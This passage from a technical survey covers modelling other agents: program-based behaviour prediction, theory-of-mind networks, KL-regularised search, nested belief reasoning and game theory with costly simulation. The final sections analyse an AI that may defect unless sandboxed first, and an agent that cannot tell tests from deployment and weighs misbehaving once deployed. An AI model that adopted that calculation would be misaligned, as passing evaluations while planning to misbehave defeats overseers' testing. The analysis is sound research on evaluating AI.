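| Percentage of actions predicted | Scripted agents (Construction) | People (Construction) | Language-model agents (Partnr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52.2 | 32.9 | 53.7 |
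| Direct prompting | 34.0 | 17.6 | 33.3 |
| AutoToM | 20.2 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Random guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.3 |

ROTE also beat behaviour cloning in all three settings. In Construction, the cloning network had trained on 900 recorded runs by the same ten scripted agents, while ROTE used only 20 steps of the run it had to predict. ROTE therefore needed much less data about the particular agent, but its language model had already trained on a vast amount of text and code, which probably included many grid worlds and programs for moving around them. The cloning network was trained from scratch and had to learn to interpret images of the grid, whereas ROTE's programs received the positions of walls, blocks and agents as coordinates. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the experiment how much of ROTE's advantage came from representing behaviour as code.

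### How strong the comparison is

The result for inverse planning warrants particular caution. AutoToM, the inverse planning method tested, did about as well as random guessing with people and in Partnr. With two of the three language models tested, it scored zero on every dataset. Random guessing would get about one action in six right in Construction, so a score of zero suggests that the system was failing to produce usable answers. Jha and colleagues used the best language model for each rival method, but AutoToM's had only 8 billion parameters. A hand-built planner with a list of the possible goals might have done much better.

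All the language models were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and ROTE's accuracy depended heavily on which one it used. On the scripted agents, its best accuracy was 52.2% with a model specialised for code and 31.2% with a general model of the same size.

Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to watch 20 steps of a run and predict the next five actions. ROTE was about as accurate as the human predictors, both for scripted agents and for people acting out the routines. The human predictors had seen three extra runs by the same agent, which should have helped them. The study found no significant difference, but it was too small to establish that the two are equally accurate.

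The results behind the averages also varied by task. ROTE did better than people on some repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People did much better when the agent had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The ten players were acting out routines that Jha and colleagues had invented, so the study provides little evidence about how well ROTE would predict people pursuing their own aims.

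ROTE lets users decide how strictly the programs must follow a fixed set of states and transitions, like those of a traffic light. Strict rules worked about as well as loose ones for the scripted agents, because those agents did work this way. An intermediate setting worked best for people. In Partnr, the strictest setting reduced accuracy from 53.7% to 44.0% with the code model.

### New layouts and longer predictions

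To test extrapolation, Jha and colleagues showed each method 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour in one layout, then moved the agent to another layout and had the method predict its next ten actions. ROTE kept the same programs and weights. Its accuracy fell but remained significantly higher than that of the other methods. A program such as "go left until you hit a wall" can run in a new layout because it refers to whatever wall is there. Inverse planning should have a similar advantage, because a goal and a planner can also be applied to a new map, but AutoToM's poor results make this experiment a weak test of that idea.

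Programs also save time on long predictions. Jha and colleagues timed every method on Nvidia L40 graphics processors. For a single prediction, ROTE was slower than behaviour cloning and direct prompting because it first had to write and check its programs. Each later prediction only required running those programs, while direct prompting and AutoToM had to generate new text at every step.

The total time for n predictions is therefore roughly

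ROTE: writing time + n × running time

Direct prompting: n × prompting time

As an invented example, if writing the programs took 60 seconds, running them took 0.01 seconds per prediction and each prompt took 2 seconds, ROTE would be slower than direct prompting for fewer than about 30 predictions. For 100 predictions, ROTE would take 61 seconds and direct prompting 200. Jha and colleagues found the same pattern, with ROTE's total time growing orders of magnitude more slowly. ROTE saves time only while the other agent keeps to its routine, because the system has to write new programs if the agent changes.

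### Stronger language models

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) gave a harder version of this problem to twelve much stronger language models. The models had to reconstruct 75 hidden programs that played five games, including poker and a tank battle. The longest programs had more than 400 lines. A model watched a hidden program play 20 opponents, wrote its own version, checked where the two chose different actions, and revised its code. It did this for five rounds, with new games each time. The score was the average distance between the two programs' actions, from 0 for identical actions to a maximum of 1.

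GPT-5 reached an average distance of 0.16 by watching and revising. Rahmani and colleagues also tried a method based on ROTE, in which GPT-5 wrote five separate programs after one round of games and kept the one that best explained those games. This did worse, with an average distance of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini also did worse with the ROTE-style method, at 0.28 compared with 0.23 for revising.

These figures don't overturn the earlier result, because the ROTE-style method saw only one round of games instead of five, wrote 5 programs instead of 30, and used a single program instead of a weighted vote. The figures do show that writing a few programs and choosing the best is a poor substitute for correcting a program against new evidence. In the tank game, the ROTE-style method did worse than a baseline that took the closest of five randomly chosen programs by other players (0.17 against 0.10). Those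 players' programs were evidently quite similar, so a learner given this information could have started much closer to the answer.

The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the method. The weakest model's program was 34% closer to the hidden program than a simple starting program was, and GPT-5's was 72% closer. ROTE's original accuracy figures came from far smaller models, so the method could probably do much better now. Stronger models might also improve direct prompting and AutoToM, so it isn't clear whether ROTE's lead over them would grow or shrink.

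Rahmani and colleagues also let the learners probe the hidden program with opponents they wrote themselves, which bears on the exploration trap. Probing helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average distance fell by only 0.013. Passive watching probably worked well because the hidden programs faced 20 different opponents in each round, so the recordings already contained varied reactions. In the driving study, however, the off-policy recordings showed only mild reactions to the robot, and the black box couldn't extrapolate from them to the stronger reaction it needed to predict.

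Probing also takes skill. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most from it, with its average distance falling from 0.26 to 0.20. GPT-5.4-mini gained nothing on average, and often used an opponent that stood still or did nothing. None of the hidden programs changed its strategy in response to being tested, but a human driver who notices a robot edging into a gap may close it.

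## Simulating an agent that differs from oneself

Own-policy simulation requires only that the observer would choose as the other agent does in the situation at hand. Two robots with different motors and software can meet this condition if both take the shortest clear route. But if one robot has an out-of-date map, it may choose a different route from the other even when the two are identical in design.

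In the warehouse, the observer put the probability of shelf A at 0.75 after seeing its colleague roll left. Suppose the 90% and 30% used in that calculation came from the observer's own policy. The table shows the correct answer when the colleague differs from the observer in just one respect.

| What differs | Example | P(left given A) | P(left given B) | Correct P(A given left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
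| Nothing | | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| What it sees | It sees a pallet on the right that the observer can't see | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| What it believes | Its old map shows the two shelves the wrong way round | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| What it wants | It may equally well want a charger at the left end | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| What it can do | It has to roll left before it can turn round | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
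| How well it plans | It picks half its moves at random | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The observer would answer 0.75 in every row, and its calculation would not reveal the mistake. In the old-map case, it would predict the next few moves correctly, because the colleague does keep going left. The error would become visible only when the colleague reaches shelf A, finds the wrong items and turns back.

What an agent sees, believes and wants are inputs to its decision, so an observer that knows them can run its own policy on them. Abilities and planning skill are part of the decision process, so the observer has to change that process, for example by giving its planner a wider turning circle or a shorter search. Learning to correct for differences in what agents see has turned out to be hard, even though this distinction suggests it should be among the easiest corrections, since the observer can often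 see which way the other agent is facing.

### A competitive feeding game

In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda (2025) tested whether a network could use its own experience to work out what an opponent believes. Their game imitates experiments in which chimpanzees compete for food. A large treat and a small one go into two of five boxes, and may then change places. An opponent faces the player across the boxes but sometimes can't see them.

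The opponent claims the box where it last saw the large treat. If it never saw the large treat, it goes for the small one, and if it saw neither, it takes box 2. The player sees everything and should take the best treat that the opponent will leave. For example, if the large treat moves while the opponent can't see, the opponent goes to the old box and the player can take the large treat.

The player's network has two matching halves, one for the player and one for the opponent. Each half has one part that perceives the treats, one that forms a belief about where they ended up, and one that chooses a box. The half for the opponent must also estimate when the opponent can see. The opponent's predicted choice then feeds into the player's own decision.

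With hand-written rules in every part, this design chose correctly in every trial. Michelson and colleagues then replaced one part at a time, and sometimes a whole half, with small neural networks. These learned only from which box the player should have chosen, never from what the opponent saw or believed. There were four levels of test:

1. *Solo*: there is no opponent.
2. *Informed*: the opponent sees everything.
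3. *Simple*: the opponent has missed the large treat or both treats, and has seen no swaps.
4. *Complex*: this covers all other cases, including false beliefs about where a treat is.

Each training set contained one level and all the easier ones, so the researchers could test a network on harder levels than those it was trained on. Choosing at random would score 20%.

The parts that handle the player's own perception stayed close to perfect at every level. The part that judges what the opponent can see scored only about 40–52% on the complex level after training on easier ones. This split between self and other had exceptions. The part that forms the player's own beliefs reached only 88%, and two of the parts that model the opponent, those for perceiving treats and forming beliefs, generalised to the complex level once training included the simple one. When training included all four levels,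 nearly every version exceeded 98%, so the networks could represent the solution but did not learn it from easier examples. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same pattern in a network without separate parts.

One remedy, suggested by simulation theory, is to make the player use the same part for itself and for the opponent. Michelson and colleagues tried training the shared part on both roles and training it on the player's role alone. Neither method gave a consistent gain. Sharing the treat or belief parts didn't help, and sharing the decision part, or all the parts, helped only marginally.

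This is probably because the player watches every treat from start to finish. It has to work out what the opponent believes after missing a swap, but its belief part has practised only on complete information, so nothing in its training teaches it to handle gaps correctly.

Michelson and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding up to half of the moments, chosen at random, from the player. This improved the shared part for perceiving treats but didn't consistently help the others. The player may still have had too little experience of missing things, because it received five differently masked views of each trial and combined the resulting beliefs. If the masks were independent and each hid half the moments, all five would hide the same moment only once in 32 times. A companion abstract, *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (2025), also describes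 having the player and opponent swap roles, which would let the player miss things without artificial masking.

The paper notes several limits on the result. It tested simple feedforward networks, and recurrent networks or transformers may be better at reasoning about sequences. The training signal was also limited, since nobody told the player "Your prediction was wrong, I believed X", whereas people learn about minds through years of interaction. Combining learned parts with hand-written ones may also have made learning harder. I'd add that the hand-written version also simulated the opponent, and it never failed. The networks had trouble learning which inputs to give the simulation.

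### Anchoring a planner to observed behaviour

An observer can also correct for differences that nobody has identified, if it has records of how agents like the other one behave. It fits an imitation model to the records by behaviour cloning, and then lets its planner depart from that model only where departing pays. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method of this kind called piKL. It assumes that each player tries to maximise

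expected reward − λ × D_KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, τ is the imitation model, or *anchor*, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far π has moved from τ. If Q(a) is the expected reward of action a, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

This is the inverse planning formula with β = 1/λ and an added factor, τ(a). Inverse planning treats all actions as equally likely before accounting for their value, while piKL uses τ(a) to give more weight to actions that agents have tended to take.

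Suppose robots in the logs turn left at a junction 80% of the time, but the planner calculates that turning right would save the colleague one second. If a second counts as one point, the odds of left against right are 4 × e^(−1/λ).

| λ | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|
| Very large (pure imitation) | 80% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 3% |
| Close to 0 (optimal play) | 0% |

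The prediction switches from one turn to the other at λ = 0.72. If the two turns were equally fast, it would stay at 80% for any λ, because the records alone determine the prediction when the planner rates the options equally.

Jacob and colleagues built piKL for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Players reveal their orders simultaneously, and they need one another's support even though only one can win. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk. On each turn, the imitation model generates up to 30 likely actions for every player. The program then simulates the turn over many rounds. In each round, every player chooses using a version of the formula above, with Q(a) based on how well each action would have done against the others' choices in earlier rounds. The program uses the average policy over all the rounds to predict the other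 players' moves and guide its own.

With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitation model. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. DORA, an agent trained only by self-play, predicted 29.1% of human orders. In Diplomacy, search clearly improved play but not predictions. In chess it improved both, though it predicted strong players' moves only about one percentage point better, and only with a suitable weight on the anchor.

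An agent that uses piKL to model people shouldn't necessarily play like them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore had their agent, Diplodocus, simulate other players with generally higher values of λ than its own, which makes them more attached to habit than it is. It treats them as a mixture of types, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and after the opening turn it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001.

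Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, so an average player would score about 14%. The two versions scored 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among those who played at least five games. DORA scored 13%. A program trained to exploit the pure imitation model scored lower than Diplodocus, at 23%, perhaps because that model makes blunders that people avoid. The margins of error were about 4 points, so the tournament alone doesn't establish that Diplodocus was better than the exploiting program or the best humans.

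More recent work applies the idea to driving. *SPACeR* (2025) trains cars in self-play while keeping their behaviour close to that of a large pretrained model of human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how little human data is enough. They fitted a model to 30 minutes of human driving, then trained a policy in self-play, rewarding it only for reaching its destination safely and penalising it for departing from the model.

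The trained car caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes when it drove among replays of recorded human traffic, compared with 2.1% for a car trained by self-play without an anchor. An imitation model caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes when trained on 52 days of driving and in 12.5% when trained on only 30 minutes.

How closely each car followed the path of the human it replaced matters more for agent modelling. The car's position along the road differed from the human's by 13.3 metres without an anchor and 5.6 metres with one. The unanchored car rushed because its training discounted later rewards, while people mostly want to arrive on time. A car that used its own unanchored policy to predict human drivers would predict that they rush too. The anchor reduced this error although nobody had specified what people want.

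The imitation model trained on 52 days of data still resembled human driving most closely, with a realism score of 0.755 against 0.725 for the anchored policy and 0.680 for pure self-play. It may therefore be the better predictor where that much data exists. The replayed cars couldn't react to the test car, and in the 200 hardest scenes the anchored policies caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time.

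### When inferring a parameter is enough

An anchor needs records, even if only half an hour of them. An observer sometimes needs to see only a few moves if it knows the *form* of the difference and only has to estimate its size, such as the value of λ. Suppose the colleague at the junction is equally likely to have λ = 10 or λ = 0.2, and it turns right. The probability of a right turn is 22% if λ = 10 and 97% if λ = 0.2, so this single turn raises the probability that λ is 0.2 from 50% to 82%.

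Planning depth can also be modelled this way. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. Their method inferred how far each agent looked ahead and how much it valued each exit. It recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A model that explained bad moves as random slips predicted 20% and could not distinguish the short-sighted agents from the far-sighted ones. Trying every depth takes little extra computation, because a 20-step search also produces the answers for shorter searches. The test was easy, however, because the method assumed the same kind of search that had generated the data. On human chess moves, the gain over an existing method was at most about half a percentage point.

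Some biases make an agent act against its own preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), an agent passes a donut shop on its way to a vegetarian café and gives in to temptation. Over three trips it eats donuts twice. A model that assumes consistent preferences infers that the agent prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model allows for agents that overvalue immediate rewards, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. People asked to explain similar behaviour also mentioned temptation.

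False beliefs are harder, because a different goal can often explain the same moves. The observer can infer both together:

P(goal, belief | moves) ∝ P(moves | goal, belief) × P(goal) × P(belief)

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a fuller version in which beliefs change as the agent sees more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the colleague has the old map. After the colleague moves left once, the probability that it wants shelf A is 0.70, and after a second move left it is 0.82. The probability cannot rise above 0.9, however many times the colleague moves left, because a robot that wants A and has the new map moves just like one that wants B and has the old map. To be more certain, the observer needs other evidence, such as the date of the colleague's last update or what it does when it finds the wrong shelf.

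It can be just as hard to infer what an agent fails to notice. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to overlook ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 trips per driver, they could estimate a tendency to overlook cones better than a tendency to overlook parked cars. In this model, the penalty for hitting a parked car is ten times the penalty for hitting a cone, so even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually pay attention to them, and their behaviour provides little evidence of the bias.

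More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent plans. A robot that wants shelf A and always chooses the best action behaves exactly like a robot that wants to avoid shelf A and always chooses the worst. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far an agent can depart from each standard assumption about planning before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

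This limit matters less for prediction than for inferring goals. All the explanations that fit the colleague's whole policy make the same forecasts in the same warehouse. Their forecasts differ when something changes, for instance when the colleague receives a new map. The differences between the explanations also matter when the observer wants to help the colleague and has to know its goal.

Differences in ability are often the easiest to measure. For example, an observer can learn a robot's turning circle by watching it turn anywhere, without knowing its goal. Differences in goals are also easy to measure if the true goal is among those the observer considers possible.

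An observer needs data to predict behavior that depends on habit or convention. When two robots meet head-on in a wide aisle, passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, so neither robot can predict the other's choice from an estimate of its goal, map or planning depth. If the fleet has a common habit, the observer can predict the choice from records of the fleet, but to predict a robot that breaks the habit, it needs records of that robot.

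## What it costs to simulate an agent that is simulating others

When a robot simulates a colleague that is also simulating the robot, the cost multiplies with each level of nesting.

Suppose each robot has five actions (four directions and waiting) and plans four steps ahead, so it has 5⁴ = 625 possible plans. A robot that ignores its colleague can score all 625 and pick the best. If the colleague will react to what the robot does, the robot has to predict the colleague's reply to each of its own plans, and each prediction requires a search through the colleague's 625 plans. If the colleague also considers how the robot would reply to each of those plans, the search becomes 625 times larger again.

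| Levels | Plans to evaluate | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0.0006 seconds |
| 2 | 390,625 | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | 244,140,625 | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 152,587,890,625 | 42 hours |

A computer 625 times as fast could simulate only one more level. Uncertainty about goals increases the computation further. If each simulated robot might have either of two goals, three levels take nearly a billion evaluations.

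### Solving from the bottom up

The numbers multiply because the robot solves its colleague's problem again for each of its own plans. If both robots choose at the same moment, the colleague can't see the robot's plan and so can't respond to it. The robot then needs only one prediction of the colleague for all 625 plans.

*Level-k reasoning* takes advantage of this. A level-0 agent acts at random or follows a simple rule. A level-1 agent makes the best reply to a level-0 agent, a level-2 agent to a level-1 agent, and so on. A robot that starts at the bottom solves each level once and stores the answer, so three levels take 3 × 625 = 1,875 evaluations instead of 244 million. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, show that stochastic games in which everyone sees the state allow the same saving. An agent at level K solves about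 K ordinary planning problems at the start and none after that. If it revises its estimate of its colleague's level, it only looks up a different stored policy.

Level-k reasoning assumes that the other agent is exactly one level below. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a milder assumption. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, a player who takes k steps of thinking expects to meet a mixture of players who take anywhere from 0 to k − 1 steps. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

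f(k) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. With τ = 1.5, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take more. A two-step player ignores everyone who takes two or more steps and rescales the remaining shares to total 100%, so it expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one.

The two theories give different advice in the "beauty contest" game, where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If players who take no steps average 50, the others in a large group choose as follows:

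| Steps of thinking | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 10 | 23 |

With more steps of reasoning, level-k guesses keep falling towards 0, the equilibrium choice, but cognitive hierarchy guesses level off because few players take many steps and adding them hardly changes the mixture. Camerer and colleagues proved that beyond some depth, a cognitive hierarchy player gains nothing by thinking further.

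The mixture takes more computation if the agent is still learning about its colleague. Zhu, Pan and colleagues let the agent revise τ after each round by averaging the levels it has seen with its starting estimate. Suppose its starting estimate is 1.5, weighted as two observations, and it then sees its colleague play at levels 2, 2 and 3. The new estimate is (3 + 7) / (2 + 3) = 2. This changes the mixture at every level, so the agent has to solve about K planning problems again. Even that relies on an approximation in which the agent chooses actions as if it will know its colleague's level from the next step on, so it has no reason to choose actions that would reveal that level. The framework has not yet been tested in experiments.

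### When the other agent has private beliefs

The robot can reuse stored policies only while its colleague's actions depend on things both can see. If those actions depend on the colleague's private beliefs, the robot needs a prediction for every belief the colleague might hold. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the standard framework for this, the *interactive POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state and must act on a belief about it. In the interactive version, the agent also has beliefs about the other agent's model, which includes that agent's own beliefs and rewards.

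Such beliefs could nest forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build them up from the bottom and stop at a fixed level:

- A *level-0* belief covers only the physical state, such as a 70% chance that a pallet blocks the aisle. The agent treats others' actions as noise.
- A *level-1* belief also covers the other agent's level-0 models. The robot might think it 40% likely that its colleague expects a pallet.
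- A *level-2* belief also covers the other agent's level-1 models, including what the colleague thinks the robot expects.

After every step, a level-1 robot has to predict what its colleague would do under each model, guess what the colleague then saw, and revise the colleague's beliefs as the colleague would. At level 2, each of those revisions contains another set of the same calculations.

If the agent considers M models at each level, solving a problem nested to level l means solving about Mˡ POMDPs. With ten models, that is 10 at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Even without nesting, POMDPs are hard to solve. With a finite planning horizon they are PSPACE-hard, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. With an infinite horizon they are undecidable, which means that no program can solve all of them.

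Sampling reduces the computation needed. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, represent a belief by N "particles", each a guess at the physical state and the other agent's model. For each particle, their *interactive particle filter* predicts the other agent's action, samples what happens next, and updates the other agent's beliefs by running the same filter one level down. It then compares the particles with what the agent observed and replaces those that fit badly with copies of those that fit well.

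With K other agents, the filter has to solve about (KN)ˡ models. For a fixed level, this number grows only polynomially with the number of agents, whereas the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially. But the number of models still grows exponentially with the level, l. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz timed the filter on a small problem in which two agents listen to find out which of two doors has a tiger behind it. With 1,000 particles, an update took 0.33 seconds at level 1 and 11 minutes 41 seconds at level 2, about 2,100 times as long. A modern computer would shorten both times, but the ratio would be similar.

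Accuracy is also harder to guarantee at level 2. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz derived an error bound for level 1 but found no useful bound for deeper nesting. When the other agent's beliefs are themselves approximate, a tiny error in them can change which action it is predicted to choose, and the new prediction may be the worst one for the observer to act on.

Other methods simplify the nested agents. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's behavior as if everyone could see the state, so prediction time grows only in proportion to the depth and the planning horizon. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) limits the depth and also considers fewer possibilities at each deeper level. For example, considering 8 possibilities at the first level, 4 at the second and 2 at the third gives 64 chains of imagined agents, while considering 8 at every level gives 512. An agent can also train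 a network to imitate the slow calculation, as in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023).

### How many levels are worth computing

In most of the experiments so far, agents gained little from going beyond two or three levels of modelling each other. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) made simulated agents compete in four games. An agent with first-order theory of mind models its opponent's beliefs and goals, and a second-order agent also models its opponent as modelling the agent's own beliefs and goals. Both clearly beat opponents that reasoned less deeply, but third-order agents had only a limited further advantage.

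The small number of actions in rock-paper-scissors can't fully explain this pattern. If a level-0 player chooses rock, level 1 chooses paper, level 2 scissors, and level 3 rock again, so deeper reasoning soon runs out of new choices. But de Weerd and colleagues found the same pattern in all four of their games, including a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors, where the cycle is longer, and a bidding game played over several rounds.

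The four games were purely competitive, but results from other settings are similar. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), the same researchers found diminishing returns above the second order among agents that traded. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) reports a slightly higher limit of three levels in a negotiation game, whether the partner is a program or a person.

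The useful depth of simulation depends on how deeply the other agents think. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits people's choices in many games. In beauty contest experiments, the group average is typically between 20 and 35. If it is 30, the winning number is two-thirds of that, or 20. A level-2 player's guess of 22 is close, while a level-10 player's guess of 1 is far off. According to *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems*, people reach three or four levels in a numerical variant of rock-paper-scissors that they find less taxing, but sometimes struggle with two when the payoffs are complicated.

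When agents need to coordinate, an extra level of reasoning can do harm. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow aisle and one has to give way. A level-0 robot drives on. A level-1 robot expects that and gives way, and a level-2 robot expects the other to give way and drives on. A level-1 and a level-2 robot pass smoothly, but two level-1 robots both wait and two level-2 robots block each other. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) therefore has agents estimate their partner's level and adapt to it, instead of reasoning as deeply as they can.

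An agent that stops early is exposed to a rival that reasons one level further. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that, in their own framework, an agent with a fixed limit may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. An opponent's depth is also hard to infer from its behaviour, because different levels often choose the same action, as levels 0 and 3 do in rock-paper-scissors. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by using games in which every level up to 10 leads to a different choice.

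### Simulation at a price

Besides choosing how deeply to simulate, an agent can decide each time whether to simulate at all, and others may behave differently if they know that it might. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) treats simulation as an additional action in a game, one that lowers the payoff of the player who takes it.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI system manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each make $25,000. If it defects, she loses her $100,000 and the company gets $150,000. She can also walk out. For $7,000, she can have a programmer run the AI in a sandbox, which reveals exactly what it will do. She then trusts it only if it is going to cooperate. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

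| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulate, then decide | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the company does better by having the AI defect whenever Alice trusts it. She expects this and walks out, so both get nothing.

Even with simulation, it isn't stable for Alice always to check and the AI always to cooperate. If the AI always cooperates, she can save $7,000 by not checking, and once she stops checking, the company prefers defection. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between two options.

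Let d be the probability that the AI defects. Alice is willing to mix trusting and simulating only if they pay the same:

25(1 − d) − 100d = 25(1 − d) − 7

The first terms cancel, which leaves 100d = 7, so d = 7%. At that rate, checking has a 7% chance of saving Alice 100, so its expected saving equals its cost of 7.

Let q be the probability that she simulates. Cooperating always earns the company 25, while defecting earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she checks. The company is indifferent when

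25 = 150(1 − q)

so 1 − q = 1/6, and Alice checks five times in six. On average she makes $16,250 and the company makes $25,000, so both do better than if she had walked out.

The price of simulation appears in the first equation but not in the second. If it falls from 7 to 1, Alice still checks five times in six, but the AI defects 1% of the time instead of 7%. Her average profit in thousands of dollars is 25 − 1.25c, where c is the price, so it rises to $23,750. Her profit reaches zero at a price of 20, and above that she walks out. As the price falls below 20, her rate of checking therefore jumps from zero to five-sixths and stays there. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern is typical. Between a finite number of breakpoints in the price, the simulator's strategy can stay the same while the other player's changes linearly with the price.

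How often Alice checks depends on how much the company gains from defection. If it gained 75 instead of 150, she would need to check only two times in three. If she stood to lose 200 instead of 100, she would check just as often, but the AI would defect half as often.

Kovařík and colleagues also proved that a low enough simulation cost makes a better outcome for both players possible in every game where the only obstacle is lack of trust in the simulated player, excluding some games with ties. It doesn't guarantee that outcome. In Alice's game, the old equilibrium remains at any positive cost, because if she is sure that the AI will defect, she has no reason to pay to confirm it.

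### When the ability to simulate does harm

Simulation can hurt both players when cooperation depends on one of them keeping a secret. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second person then locks the profits behind a four-letter password. If the first person guesses the password and steals the money, the first person gets 200 and the second gets −10. If the guess is wrong, the first person goes to prison and gets −999. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation nobody would try to guess.

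If the first person can simulate the second one choosing a password, stealing earns more than honesty whenever the simulation costs less than 100, because theft yields 200 minus that cost and honesty yields 100. The second person foresees this and refuses to join, so neither gets the 100. Both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

The ability to simulate another player can also hurt only the player who has it, even when using it is free and voluntary. In one small game, the first player normally gets 2 and the second gets 1. Once the second player expects to be simulated, it can switch to an option that would otherwise be a mistake, because the first player will predict the choice and adapt to it. The first player then gets 1 and the second gets 2. A robot that always checks whether its colleague will give way has much the same problem, because the colleague can switch to never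 giving way.

### Less than perfect simulation

These results assume that simulation reveals the AI's exact action even if it chooses at random, but Alice may only be able to learn the probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) showed in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that simulation then no longer helps in the simple trust game. In their version, cooperation pays 20 each, defection costs Alice 100 and pays the company 100, and simulation costs 2. The company can submit an AI that cooperates only 83.3% of the time (100/120), which makes Alice's expected profit from trusting it about zero. That is just enough for her to trust the AI after simulating it, but not enough to recover the 2 she paid. She therefore never simulates, and walks out as before.

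Giving Alice a more cautious option restores cooperation. Suppose she can also trust the AI partially, which pays 10 each if it cooperates but costs her only 25, and pays the company 25, if it defects. She prefers full trust only if the AI cooperates with a probability p such that

20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p)

which means p must be at least 75/85, or about 88%. The company wants full trust, so it mostly submits an AI that cooperates 88% of the time. This leaves Alice an expected profit of about 5.9, enough to cover the cost of simulation. She sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without looking. The company occasionally submits an AI that always defects, and the same kind of indifference calculation as before puts this at 2/25, or 8% of the time.

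Weaker simulation can also be better for both players. Someone who generates a password at random is safe from a simulator that learns only the probabilities, so the business in the earlier example could go ahead.

Alice might not even learn the probabilities, and might only see how the AI acts in a few test runs. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers a simulator that tests an agent one or more times and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. The agent can't tell a test from the real thing. An agent that misbehaves 10% of the time has only a 12% chance of passing 20 tests. Testing also changes what the agent prefers to do. Suppose it gets 1 for behaving well once deployed, 3 for misbehaving and 0 if it fails a test. If it behaves well with probability p and faces n tests, it expects

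pⁿ × (p + 3(1 − p))

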